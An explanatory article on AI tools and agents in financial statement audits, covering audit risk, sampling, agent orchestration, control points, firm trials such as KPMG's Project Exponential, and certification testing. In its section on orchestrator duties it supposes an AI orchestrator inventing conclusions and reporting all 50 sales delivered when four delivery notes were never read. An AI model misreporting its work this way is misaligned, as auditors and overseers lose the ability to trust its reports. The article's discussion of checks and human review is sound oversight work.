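# AI in Financial Auditing: Finding Errors and Checking the AI's Work

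## What a financial audit has to show and where AI enters

A financial statement audit is an independent examination of an organisation's published accounts, which consist of the balance sheet, the income and cash flow statements, and explanatory notes. Management prepares the accounts and remains responsible for them. The auditor, usually an outside accounting firm, gathers evidence about the figures and signs a report that contains an opinion. Ordinarily, the opinion is that the accounts present the organisation's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. If the evidence does not support that conclusion, the auditor qualifies the opinion, gives an adverse one or declines to give any.

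Investors, lenders and suppliers rely on the auditor's opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. The same need arises with public money. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's handbook for audits of federal bodies, gives the first purpose of an audit as assuring decision makers that the financial statements are reliable. An auditor who signs a clean opinion does not vouch for the company as an investment or for every figure in its accounts.

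The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States and inspects the auditors' work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries base their own standards on. One example is *Hong Kong Standard on Auditing 200* (2021), issued by Hong Kong's accountancy institute, the HKICPA. All of these bodies require auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which covers general responsibilities, the auditor must be independent both in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable investor.

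Auditors offer reasonable assurance, which IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* describes as high but not absolute because an audit has inherent limitations. Auditors work to a deadline and a budget. Many figures are estimates of things that have not happened yet, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Dishonest managers can forge documents and agree on a story, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, though it requires further work when something suggests a forgery. The assurance still covers fraud. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US securities regulator, the SEC, warns that auditors who concentrate on the risk of error may overlook the risk of fraud.

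### Misstatements, assertions and evidence

A misstatement is a difference between what the financial statements show and what the accounting rules require, whether error or fraud caused it. Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of someone relying on the statements. Suppose a wholesaler records £50 million of sales, and the auditor sets materiality for the accounts as a whole at £1.5 million. Because errors in several accounts can add up, the auditor sets a lower limit for each account, called its tolerable misstatement, which in this example is £1 million for sales. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors consider the nature and cause of misstatements as well as their size, since a small fraud ordinarily has wider implications than a small mistake.

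When management publishes accounts, it makes claims about every line in them. Auditors call these claims assertions, and the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, sorts them into five categories. For the wholesaler's stock, existence means that the goods are in the warehouse, and completeness means that the books leave none out. Valuation concerns the amount, including any write-down for goods that nobody will buy. Rights and obligations concern whether the wholesaler owns the goods or is storing them for somebody else. Presentation and disclosure concern how the accounts classify and describe the stock.

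The assertion determines where a test has to start. To check that recorded sales occurred, an auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the invoices and delivery notes behind them. To check that the ledger is complete, the auditor starts from another record, for example the shipping log, and looks for the matching entries in the ledger. Software that matches every ledger entry to an invoice tests only whether recorded sales occurred, because an unrecorded sale has no ledger entry to match.

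Audit evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. A bank's direct reply to the auditor is generally more reliable than the company's own record of its balance, and an original document is generally more reliable than a scan. According to the PCAOB, collecting more evidence of the same type does not make up for its poor quality. This matters for AI because a tool can process millions of ledger lines that all come from one system under the company's control, and all of them are unreliable if that system is.

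### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks it into three components. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an assertion to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it. Auditors commonly write the relationship as a product:

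audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor wants audit risk no higher than 5% and puts inherent and control risk together at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. Inherent and control risk belong to the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but the auditor can lower detection risk by doing more or better work, or by timing it better. If the company's controls turned out to be worthless and the combined figure rose to 100%, detection risk would have to fall to 5%.

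The percentages are judgements, and the PCAOB cautions that the model leaves out some of the factors that matter. The model is useful for showing how one piece of work can substitute for another. AS 2315 splits detection risk between tests of details, which check individual transactions or balances against supporting evidence, and other procedures, mainly analytical ones, which compare a recorded figure with an expected one. GAO gives an example of an analytical procedure. An auditor expects interest expense of $80 million, from an average loan of $1 billion at 8%, but finds $95 million in the books. Management shows that the rate averaged 9% and that average borrowing was $50 million higher than assumed. These two differences explain $14.5 million of the $15 million gap, and the auditor confirms both from loan statements and lenders' letters. If such procedures would miss a material misstatement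 30% of the time, the auditor can accept a 33% risk of missing it in the test of details, instead of 10%.

The same product applies when a firm uses an AI tool. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) allows a firm to tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from a tool if expected audit risk is still lower than under the alternative procedures. To use that argument, a firm needs some idea of how often the tool fails.

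### Why auditors sample

For most accounts, checking every item has cost more than the added certainty was worth, so auditors test a sample and draw a conclusion about the whole account. One common method, monetary unit sampling, treats each pound in the ledger as a separate unit with the same chance of selection.

The wholesaler's auditor can tolerate £1 million of misstatement in £50 million of sales, or 2%. If exactly 2% of the pounds were wrong, a pound drawn at random would be right with probability 0.98, and 150 pounds would all be right with probability 0.98 to the power of 150, slightly under 5%. So an auditor who draws 150 and finds no error can conclude with 95% confidence that sales are not overstated by more than £1 million. *Planning*, a chapter of the guide to the audit-sampling software jfa, gives the general formula for a sample in which the auditor expects no errors:

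sample size = −ln(0.05) ÷ tolerable rate ≈ 3 × 50 ÷ 1 = 150

A 95% confidence level suits an account where nothing else reduces the risk. With the 10% detection risk worked out above, the same formula gives a sample of 116 items, and with the 33% risk that good analytical procedures allow, it gives about 55. Planning for one error instead of none raises the wholesaler's sample from 150 items to 238.

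The auditor divides £50 million by 150 to get an interval of £333,333, chooses a random starting point, and selects the invoice containing every 333,333rd pound from there. An invoice at least as large as the interval is certain to be selected, while a £1,000 invoice has a 0.3% chance. If a selected £1,000 invoice should have been £900, the auditor applies the 10% error to the whole interval, which gives a likely misstatement of £33,333, and adds an allowance for sampling risk. The plan allowed for no errors, so even this one raises the upper limit on misstatement above £1 million. The auditor then has to do more work or seek a correction.

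A clean sample supports a conclusion about the total but provides very little evidence about any particular invoice. If an employee had invented a single sale of £100,000, the sample would have a 30% chance of including it. The method is also weak at detecting understatement, because an understated invoice has fewer pounds to select and an omitted one has none. GAO recommends it mainly for detecting overstatement, in populations where the auditor expects little misstatement overall.

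AI weakens the case for sampling because it lets auditors run some check on every item with little effort. Alkan (2026), a business journalist, reports that EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data a year, and quotes KPMG's head of audit AI on analysing entire populations "instead of sampling". The PCAOB already allows auditors to test every item, and considers this suitable when, for example, they can automate the procedure effectively.

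Full-population testing removes sampling risk, the chance that the selected items misrepresent the rest, but it does not remove what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk. An auditor can examine every document and still choose the wrong test or fail to recognise a misstatement. The FRC also points out that an AI procedure covering a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing would. For example, an auditor who checks 150 invoices against delivery notes and bank receipts learns more about each sale than they would from a program that scores 400,000 entries on their amount, date and account code.

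### Four kinds of tool

"AI" in an audit firm covers programs that work in different ways and fail in different ways.

With fixed rules, the auditor writes a condition and the program lists every item that meets it, such as entries that the same employee posted and approved, or two payments with the same invoice number. The same data always produce the same list, but a rule finds only what its writer thought of. *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) traces computer-aided audit tools back to around the 1960s.

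**Statistical anomaly detectors** learn from data what ordinary entries look like and score each item by its distance from that pattern. They can find combinations that no one wrote a rule for. But the score measures how unusual an entry is, not whether it is wrong, so a genuine one-off property sale may score high while a false invoice that resembles many real ones scores low.

**Language models** read and generate text, so auditors can use them to check contracts, minutes and emails. For example, an auditor might ask one whether any of 300 supplier contracts contains a lease. A fluent answer can still contain faults, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) groups as fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies.

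**Agents.** An agent uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with some freedom in how it proceeds. A language model called the orchestrator typically plans the work and coordinates the parts, which may include rules and anomaly detectors. Willig and Schreyer, both of the Swiss Federal Audit Office, give the example of a request to find suspicious journal entries in one quarter. The agent extracts 15,420 entries, runs a detector that flags 127 as anomalies, ranks these by risk and passes 23 to the auditor. The numbers are illustrative and don't measure accuracy. In such a process, an error in the extraction carries through every later step, and the auditor sees only a small fraction of the entries. Designers can add control points, where the agent must stop until a person has reviewed or authorised its work.

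### Counting what a tool finds and misses

Every type of screening tool flags items for follow-up, and a flagged item may or may not be a misstatement. Suppose an auditor runs a tool on 1,000 invoices and already knows which ones are misstated.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the tool finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the tool wrongly flags, here 20 of 950, or 2.1%. Low precision wastes the auditor's time, and low recall leaves errors in the accounts. Precision also falls as errors become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a tool that flagged nothing would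 classify 95% of these invoices correctly.

Detection risk concerns amounts that could be material, so the auditor cannot equate it with the missing 20% of recall, which counts items. The ten missed invoices might be wrong by £5 each or by £500,000 each. The auditor also cannot project the errors found in the flagged invoices onto the rest, as with a random sample, because the tool picked them for looking suspicious. The auditor needs other evidence for the 940 unflagged invoices, unless they are immaterial in total or earlier work already covers them.

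### Where AI fits in the course of an audit

GAO divides an audit into four phases. In the planning phase, the auditor learns how the organisation works, sets materiality and identifies where misstatements are most likely. For this phase, an AI agent can assemble a briefing that links earlier years' findings to the current figures.

The auditor next examines the company's own safeguards, called internal controls, and tests whether they work. A language model can compare the description of each control with set criteria. The FRC uses this task to show how a loose prompt can lead to errors. If the prompt covers controls only one at a time, the model may miss a weakness that several share and rate the controls too favourably overall.

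The testing phase includes the analytical procedures and tests of details described above. An anomaly detector can screen the year's journal entries for items to investigate. In the reporting phase, the auditor adds up the uncorrected misstatements, decides whether they are material together, and forms the opinion. A language model can draft the report from the recorded findings. The large firms are now building agents into the platforms that support all of these phases, but the person who signs the opinion is still responsible for it.

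## Deciding how much of the audit to give to AI agents

An audit firm has to decide who chooses the steps in each task it gives to an AI system. The auditor can choose them during the audit, one prompt at a time. The tool's designers can choose them beforehand and build them into a fixed workflow. Or the firm can state a goal and let an AI orchestrator plan the steps itself.

### Prompts, workflows and orchestrators

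With a single prompted task, the auditor asks the AI for one thing, such as a list of the termination clauses in a lease, then reads the answer and decides what to do next. The firm has little to build, and a person sees every output before anything else depends on it. But someone has to be present at every step, which is slow for 300 contracts, and the answer depends on how well that person wrote the prompt. The FRC notes that when staff write their own prompts, central testing may give the firm less assurance about the tool, so they may have to review its output more extensively.

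In a fixed workflow, the designers set the steps and a language model carries out some of them. One of the FRC's illustrative examples is a tool that picks out sales contracts with a higher risk of wrongly recorded revenue. Software divides each contract into indexed passages, a language model extracts and evaluates terms that may indicate risk, and a calculator turns the results into a score. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold. The model can refer a doubtful passage to a person, but it cannot add or skip steps.

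Every contract takes the same route through such a tool, so the firm can test that route thoroughly before using it. But even with added branches and loops, the tool can handle only the situations its designers thought of. For example, if a contract refers to a side letter that changes the payment terms and the letter is not in the file, a workflow with no step for missing documents will score the contract without it.

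An orchestrator could ask for the side letter, reread the contract and change the plan. It can also adapt to companies with very different records and work for long stretches without a person. But the firm is less able to test it, because it may carry out different work on each audit, and good results with one programme of work are weaker evidence about another. In the FRC's view, more autonomy often makes a system more flexible but may carry greater risk.

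A firm can choose between a fixed workflow and an orchestrator for each task, and can also let an orchestrator call fixed workflows as tools. A fixed workflow seems better when the same task is repeated many times and the steps are known. An orchestrator is more useful in an investigation, where each finding determines what to look at next.

More autonomy also has to save more work than it creates. In another of the FRC's examples, a hypothetical firm wants a tool to summarise board minutes. It considers a complex system whose summaries might be good enough that nobody would need to read the minutes, but doubts that the available models can reach that quality consistently. It decides that building a simpler tool and having an auditor read the minutes as well is a more efficient way to get enough confidence. This judgement was about the models of early 2026, and a firm would have to reassess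 it as models improve.

### The orchestrator's four duties

The FRC lists four responsibilities that designers may give an orchestrator: interpreting the goal, designing the work, integrating the outputs of other components, and managing iteration and feedback. Other parts of the system act on what the orchestrator writes, so a fault in any of the four can affect all the later work. Suppose the auditor asks an agent system to test whether the wholesaler from the previous section recorded its sales in the right year.

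**Interpreting the goal.** A company can record sales in the wrong year by entering January's sales in December, which inflates the year's revenue, or by leaving December's sales until January. If the orchestrator's restatement of the goal covers only the inflated revenue, the system may carry out every later step correctly and still miss the December sales recorded in January. The FRC classes this kind of failure as an omission.

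When an AI agent designs the audit work, the risk is faulty reasoning. For example, an audit programme that samples only December's ledger entries cannot find December deliveries that the company recorded in January, however large the sample is.

The FRC warns that a model integrating the outputs of other components may invent conclusions, attribute them to those components and state them too confidently. For example, a document reader might match 46 of 50 sales to delivery notes and return nothing for the other four because the scans are illegible. The orchestrator might then report that the company delivered all 50 before the year end. An auditor who reads only the final report would have no reason to check the four illegible notes.

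**Managing iteration and feedback.** A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). On a long job, the system has to summarize its earlier notes to make room, and the goal can change slightly each time. "Test sales over £10,000 within five days either side of the year end" might become "check large year-end sales" and later "check large December sales". The orchestrator would then use the altered instruction to decide whether to send work back or accept it as finished.

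Firms don't have to delegate all four duties. If a system performs the same task every time, its designers can write the work programme themselves and leave the orchestrator to manage its execution. They can also put limits in the workflow engine, the software that controls which component runs next, which prompt it receives and which tools it may use. The FRC's suggestions include requiring the system to record the goal, its current state and the main intermediate results, and adding a final step that tests the output against the original goal. Both address drift, provided the record holds the auditor's own words rather than the orchestrator's summary of them.

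### Errors that arise between components

A system can also fail because of how its parts combine. The FRC calls this combination risk and divides it into amplification, information distortion and interface risk.

Amplification means that later processing magnifies an error that was too small to matter where it arose. Suppose a scoring component slightly underestimates the risk at one warehouse. The orchestrator assigns fewer tests there, the tests find fewer errors, and the low error count reduces the warehouse's risk score in the next round. After several rounds, the system has almost stopped testing the warehouse.

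Information distortion can occur even if every component fairly summarises the text it receives. A contract may allow customers to return goods within 90 days unless they have resold them. One component summarises the clause as "returns within 90 days", another condenses its list of clauses to "standard return rights", and the draft finding lists no unusual terms. The exception for resold goods is now missing, although it might affect how much revenue the company can record.

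Interface errors occur when components fail to communicate as intended. One program may write credit notes as negative numbers while the next expects positive ones. Or a transfer may fail, so the receiving component gets an empty file and correctly reports that it contains no exceptions. Fixed rules about the form and content of each input and output can catch many of these errors. For example, a rule could stop the system if a component receives fewer records than the previous one sent.

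The remedies partly conflict. Splitting a complicated task into simple ones tends to improve each result, because the model can devote more computation and attention to each part. But every extra step is another opportunity for amplification or distortion, so the FRC recommends removing unnecessary steps.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent system carries out 100 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If checks catch and correct nine in ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 90%.

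| Share of errors that checks catch | Steps that stay wrong | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 0.01% | 99% |

A component that looks excellent on its own may not be reliable enough for a long chain of work. A 100-step task has a 95% chance of being entirely right only if errors remain in no more than about one step in 2,000.

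In practice the steps are not independent, because they share a model, a set of prompts and the company's data. If the extraction leaves out a subsidiary in one audit out of 100, and all 100 steps use the extracted data, the average number of wrong steps per audit is still one. However, 99% of audits are entirely right, and every step is wrong in the other 1%. In this example, assuming independence, as the 37% figure does, overstates how often an audit contains an error and understates how many steps are wrong when it does.

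A check can fail for the same reasons as the work it checks. If the same model writes a conclusion and reviews it, it may misread the same clause twice. A check that should catch nine errors in ten might then catch only half, and the chance of a fully correct run would fall from 90% to 61%. The FRC therefore suggests using different models, with different capabilities and biases, although it considers that the same model can still give a meaningful review if the prompt sets different priorities.

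Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so a component that is right 99% of the time on correct inputs may do much worse on faulty ones. But many errors, such as a wrong date on a £40 invoice, would not affect the audit. None of the percentages in the table is therefore the probability of a wrong audit opinion. A firm cannot calculate that probability by multiplying the accuracies of the parts, and has to test the whole system as well.

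### KPMG's Project Exponential

In 2026 KPMG tried AI agents on a whole audit in a trial called Project Exponential, which became public in November through a *Financial Times* report. More than 100 agents reviewed the finances of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London, while KPMG's normal team audited the same company. Umesh (2026), in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, notes that auditors had used AI for individual tasks before, but not throughout a major UK audit. KPMG did not use the agents' review to sign off the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

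Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months and operated it. The agents worked in every phase of the audit. They gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. KPMG says the system logs every interaction, down to the character, with a timestamp.

People still set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the company and from earlier audits, and challenged their conclusions. Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, adds that staff checked the work throughout and signed off the results of the AI side of the trial. Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the team had a "different shape and size" from a conventional one and called human involvement "critical".

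Burnet said that in several areas the agents went "so much deeper" than the firm's accountants and asked "better questions". Part of the reason seems to be that the agents can examine more data. Burnet told Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, that they processed large datasets much faster than people and that AI lets the firm test complete populations instead of the samples it used to test. Burnet also said that the AI audit agreed with the normal one "in most cases".

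In at least one case, an auditor had to take over because an agent could not match regulations with the company's documents. Unlike screening a ledger, this task requires the agent to work out which rules apply to the company, find the passages that show whether it complied, and recognise when a passage that should exist is missing. KPMG has not said which part went wrong.

KPMG has also not published how many errors the agents made, how many misstatements each team found, how many hours people spent on the AI side, or what the system cost. Outsiders cannot check the firm's favourable judgement of a product that it built and has an interest in promoting. The judgement may still be right, and Burnet was open about the limits.

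Even taken at face value, agreement "in most cases" is hard to interpret. Most areas of a well-run company's accounts contain no material misstatement, so a system that found nothing anywhere would also agree with the normal audit in most cases. The disagreements are more informative, especially any in which the agents missed something the team caught. Agreement also doesn't prove the agents were right, because they and the team could have missed the same error. And since staff supplied material from earlier audits and reviewed the agents' work along the way, the trial provides little evidence of how the agents would have done alone.

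KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. Burnet cautioned that few companies have data clean enough for this, and told the *Financial Times* that the system could not yet scale to thousands of audits. Burnet also told Ingham, "I don't think AI will ever run an audit", arguing that reaching a conclusion takes human judgement, and said that the project had reinforced this view. One trial of a system built in four months can support a claim about today's agents, but not about all future ones.

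### What EY, PwC and Deloitte have deployed

The other large firms also describe their systems as end-to-end, which may mean either that auditors have some AI tool available at every stage of the audit or that a system of agents carries the work from one stage to the next. Their announcements often don't make clear which they mean, or whether they are describing this year's audits or a later goal.

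**EY.** In April 2026 EY (2026) announced the global roll-out of agents in EY Canvas, the platform that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits in more than 150 countries and territories. The roll-out followed a pilot, according to Consulting.ca's *EY integrates agentic AI into audit platform* (2026). These figures cover the whole platform and don't measure how much work agents do on a typical audit. As of August, Alkan reported, the agents could help assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions about an audit with references to sources. Most of these tasks organise the audit and don't produce evidence about the accounts. EY planned to add agents later in 2026 that gather evidence and prepare working papers, and expects agents to support all activities by 2028. Its eventual aim is what it calls an "orchestration layer", in which several agent workflows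 operate together within limits that people set.

In late 2025, PwC was using some AI tools and piloting others, according to CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025). Kyle Maryanski, who leads the programme, called an AI-integrated platform for the whole audit its "north star", which suggests that the firm did not yet have one. PwC's US firm expected to finish rolling out tools for every stage, from planning to the review of the financial statements, by 2026, according to Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year*. The firm has since said that it will have an integrated process in place for audits of calendar year 2026. The timetable is longer in Australia, where Accounting Times reports that PwC would start with five audit clients and extend the system to all its audit clients there by 2028.

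Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the *Financial Times* that the firm has also run AI through the full audit process alongside ordinary audits. This is the closest known counterpart to KPMG's trial, though press accounts describe it in far less detail. *Experience beyond numbers*, on PwC's website, describes professionals "directing, supervising, and reviewing the work".

**Deloitte** launched an agent platform called Zora in 2025. It has also rolled out an AI tool called Headstart across its Dutch practice and aims to use it to support virtually all statutory audits there. Alkan, who reports both, does not say which audit procedures either one performs, so it is hard to place Deloitte on the range from prompted tasks to orchestrators.

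KPMG uses agents in everyday work as well as in trials. It built them into its audit platform, Clara, for use by more than 95,000 auditors, according to The Trusted Professional's *KPMG Further Integrates AI Agents Into Its Audit Platform Clara*. Across the profession, people appear to be giving up routine testing first. Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant* cites an April 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that firms were reducing the human role in tests of payroll and revenue contracts as they relied more on agents. These tests recur on almost every audit, and their steps are known in advance. By contrast, the two whole-audit trials, at KPMG and PwC, each ran alongside an ordinary audit.

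### Running AI in parallel with the ordinary audit

Firms often release a new tool to a few teams before they have finished certification, the internal check that it works as intended. The FRC observes that these teams often perform the alternative procedures in full alongside the AI. The audit then doesn't depend on the tool, and the firm can compare the two sets of results. The firm does the work twice, so it cannot expect savings at this stage.

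The comparison depends on keeping the two sides separate. If the audit team sees the agents' findings before finishing its own work, it may follow them, and the two sides will seem to agree more than they would have independently. A careful firm would lock both sets of conclusions before comparing them, then investigate every difference until it knows which side was right and why. It would also count each time a person corrected an agent during the work, since the final output won't show those errors.

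A firm can roughly estimate how many misstatements both the audit team and the AI agents missed by comparing their separate lists. Suppose the team finds 12 misstatements, the agents find 10, and 8 are on both lists, so that together they have found 14. The agents caught 8 of the team's 12, or two thirds. If they caught two thirds of all the misstatements, there were 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15, and one remains undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them are in the next.

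The estimate assumes that the agents were as likely to find a misstatement that the team missed as one that it caught. This is doubtful, because the team and the agents work from the same company records, and an invoice that fools an experienced auditor may well fool an agent too. The true total is therefore more likely to be above 15 than below. With numbers this small, the estimate would also have changed a lot if one more misstatement had appeared on both lists.

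The number of parallel audits a firm needs depends on what it wants to conclude. Suppose KPMG runs all 20 of its planned audits and the agents fail seriously in none of them. The firm could then be 95% confident only that the agents would fail seriously in fewer than about 14% of audits, by the same reasoning that led to the sample of 150 in the previous section. Even this assumes that later audits resemble the first 20, which they may not if KPMG has to choose clients with unusually clean data. Evidence about single tasks builds up faster. If agents match a sales contract to its invoices 300 times in varied conditions without an error, the firm could be 95% confident that their error rate on that task is below about 1%. Parallel running can therefore justify giving agents a frequent task well before it can justify giving them a whole audit.

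### Where to put control points

A control point can come when an intermediate result is ready, before the system takes a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity. According to the FRC, the choice may depend on where the output is most likely to be deficient, how much oversight would help, and how much an unnoticed deficiency could harm the audit.

Stopping partway to check the work reduces how much of it has to be repeated. By the earlier arithmetic, 63% of runs with 100 independent steps and no other checks contain at least one error. A reviewer who looks only at the end and catches nine in ten of the faulty runs will send back 57% of all runs. If the system has to restart until a run passes, it repeats about 133 steps per audit on average, because repeated runs can fail too. With a control point after every 20 steps and an equally good reviewer, 16% of attempts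 at a block are sent back, and the average falls to about 20 repeated steps per audit. The reviewer also has a better chance of finding the cause of an error, because there are only 20 steps to search.

Equal spacing is rarely best, though, because some points in the work matter much more than others. One is when the orchestrator has written its plan. The plan is short, and reviewing it before the work starts can expose both a misread goal and a badly designed test. In the wholesaler example, an auditor who knows that sales can be recorded in the wrong year in either direction would quickly see that every test starts from December's ledger.

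Another good place for the auditor to check is right after the data extraction, because every later step depends on it. Before continuing, the auditor can compare the number of records and their total value with the company's ledger to catch an error that could otherwise affect the whole audit.

A control point is also useful wherever the system discards items. In the earlier illustration by Willig and Schreyer, the agent passes on only 23 of its 127 anomalies. An auditor who reviews only that list never sees the other 104. If the system pauses before finalizing the list, the auditor can check some of those 104 and judge whether the reasons for dropping them are sound.

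The system should require a person's authorisation before an agent emails a client or changes a record, because nobody can fully undo these actions. Designers can build this requirement into the workflow engine as a fixed rule, which is stronger than a prompt instruction that a language model may not always follow. The last necessary stop comes before draft findings become conclusions, when the auditor traces each statement back to the component that supposedly produced it. This check would reveal the four missing delivery notes.

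Some control points have no fixed place in the workflow. In the FRC's contract example, the prompt instructs the model to flag cases for human judgement whenever it is uncertain how to apply the criteria. This saves reviewers' time, but it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and the FRC warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong. The example firm therefore tests the tool with deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether it escalates them. Escalation can supplement the fixed control points but not replace them, because the model can misread a clause without flagging it.

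A control point also needs someone who can make the decision. The FRC mentions auditors who do not understand the task's purpose, lack the technical knowledge or accept the machine's output too readily. When KPMG's agent failed to match regulations with documents, the auditor who took over needed to know enough about both to complete the match. If a firm adds a control point at every step, it returns to prompting the agent one task at a time, and reviewers may start to approve results without reading them. Firms can begin with more control points than they expect to need and remove some as parallel runs show which ones catch no errors. But a control point that guards against a rare but serious error should stay, even if it has caught nothing in 20 audits.

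## Testing an AI tool before auditors rely on it

Running an AI tool alongside an ordinary audit shows how well the two agree on that audit. Before the tool replaces the ordinary procedure, the firm also needs to know how often it fails on other companies and whether auditors will use it properly. The FRC guidance of March 2026 groups what can go wrong into three risks: deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology.

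Output is deficient when the tool gets something wrong or leaves something out, such as a lease in a supplier contract. Misuse occurs when the output is sound but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool correctly summarises the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts and never looks for other obligations that the company should have provided for.

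The third risk is that the firm's methodology, its own instructions for carrying out audits, is flawed. Even if the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions, the audit can then fail to meet auditing standards. Suppose a firm tells its teams to skip other tests of whether all sales were recorded once a tool has matched every ledger entry to an invoice. This matching tests only recorded sales, so it cannot detect sales missing from the ledger.

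A firm can measure deficient output by giving the tool cases with known answers, but to measure misuse, it has to watch what auditors do with the output. To find a faulty methodology, specialists have to compare the instructions with the standards. Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of the accountancy institute ICAEW, considers misuse the hardest of the three to deal with. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he regrets that the FRC's guidance spends only a paragraph on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The guidance also mentions it briefly elsewhere.

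### Defining the use and examining the design

The UK's quality management standard for audit firms, ISQM (UK) 1, requires firms to have a system that gives reasonable assurance that their audits meet professional standards. Firms therefore certify their tools. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) treats each certification as covering a tool for a particular use, so a language model certified for board minutes must be certified separately for contracts. A firm that defines uses broadly needs fewer certifications, but each may take more work.

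Suppose a firm wants a tool that compares sales invoices with delivery notes and flags sales recorded in the wrong year. A good definition would limit the tool to sales over £10,000 within five days either side of the year end, list the documents it needs, and specify what an auditor may conclude about a sale it doesn't flag. It would also exclude businesses such as builders, which may earn revenue over the course of a contract instead of on delivery.

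The firm then examines what goes into the tool. It can check prewritten prompts for clarity and precision, but not the prompts that auditors will later write themselves. If the tool looks things up in accounting standards or earlier working papers, the firm can check that these are complete, accurate and properly indexed. It also reviews how the components fit together, and may test them one at a time. In the sales tool, testing each component might show that the text-recognition software misreads handwritten dates, which improving the language model would not fix.

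The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest UK firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certified all kinds of audit technology. All six tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them, but some had no formal written policy. Most applied the same process to every centrally certified tool, whatever its risk. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form, while the others relied on training and guidance to explain them. Some firms had older tools that had never been formally certified.

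The review mostly reflects the firms' procedures in 2024. It relies on their answers, their documents and a small sample of tools, and does not measure how often the tools were wrong. At the time, the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids, and were still planning how to adapt certification to AI. Their existing tests included comparing a tool's output with the expected output and reviewing its code. Code review is much less useful for a language model, because reading the code doesn't show how the model will interpret a delivery note, which the firm has to learn mainly from the outputs.

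### When the vendor does not disclose the training data

Most firms buy their language models, and the FRC accepts that they usually cannot obtain the training data. It does not rule out such models, but says that not having this data may affect how much testing a firm does and what kind.

The firm cannot directly check whether the model has learned from enough material like its own, but it can test the model on the sectors, languages and document types that its auditors will meet. For example, a model that has seen mostly American documents may read 03/01/2026 on a British delivery note as 1 March instead of 3 January.

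The firm also cannot know whether the model has already seen the answers. If a test uses published accounts that the company later corrected, the model may remember the correction instead of finding the error. A firm could compare the model's results on published accounts with those on private files of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the published ones, memory is a likely explanation. Private documents with newly planted errors are safer for the certification itself.

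The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), which covers documentation, lets a firm rely on independent assurance that a tool it has bought works as intended. But a report on general performance does not show that the tool can read delivery notes from the firm's own clients, so the firm may still need to run its own test.

Clark notes that most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products, and would have liked the guidance to suggest questions for vendors. A firm could ask which model version it is using, how much notice it will get before the model changes, and whether it can keep the old version while it tests the new one. It should also ask whether the vendor trains on customers' data, since this could expose client information and the test answers.

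Smaller firms have less capacity to do any of this. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, says they lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes and depend heavily on outside providers. According to ICAEW's *Last chance for audit firms to join FRC’s tech and AI sandbox* (2026), the FRC's new sandbox offers firms of all sizes support with technology and AI.

### Building a test set

The FRC lists four kinds of case that a certification test may include. For the sales tool, they might look like this:

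| Kind of case | Example | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One invoice, one legible delivery note | Whether the tool does its basic job |
| Edge | Half the goods arrive on 31 December and half on 2 January | Whether it splits the sale between years |
| Diverse | Notes from food, clothing and machinery wholesalers, some in German | Whether results hold across clients |
| Known problem | A scan with an illegible date | Whether it reports the problem or guesses |

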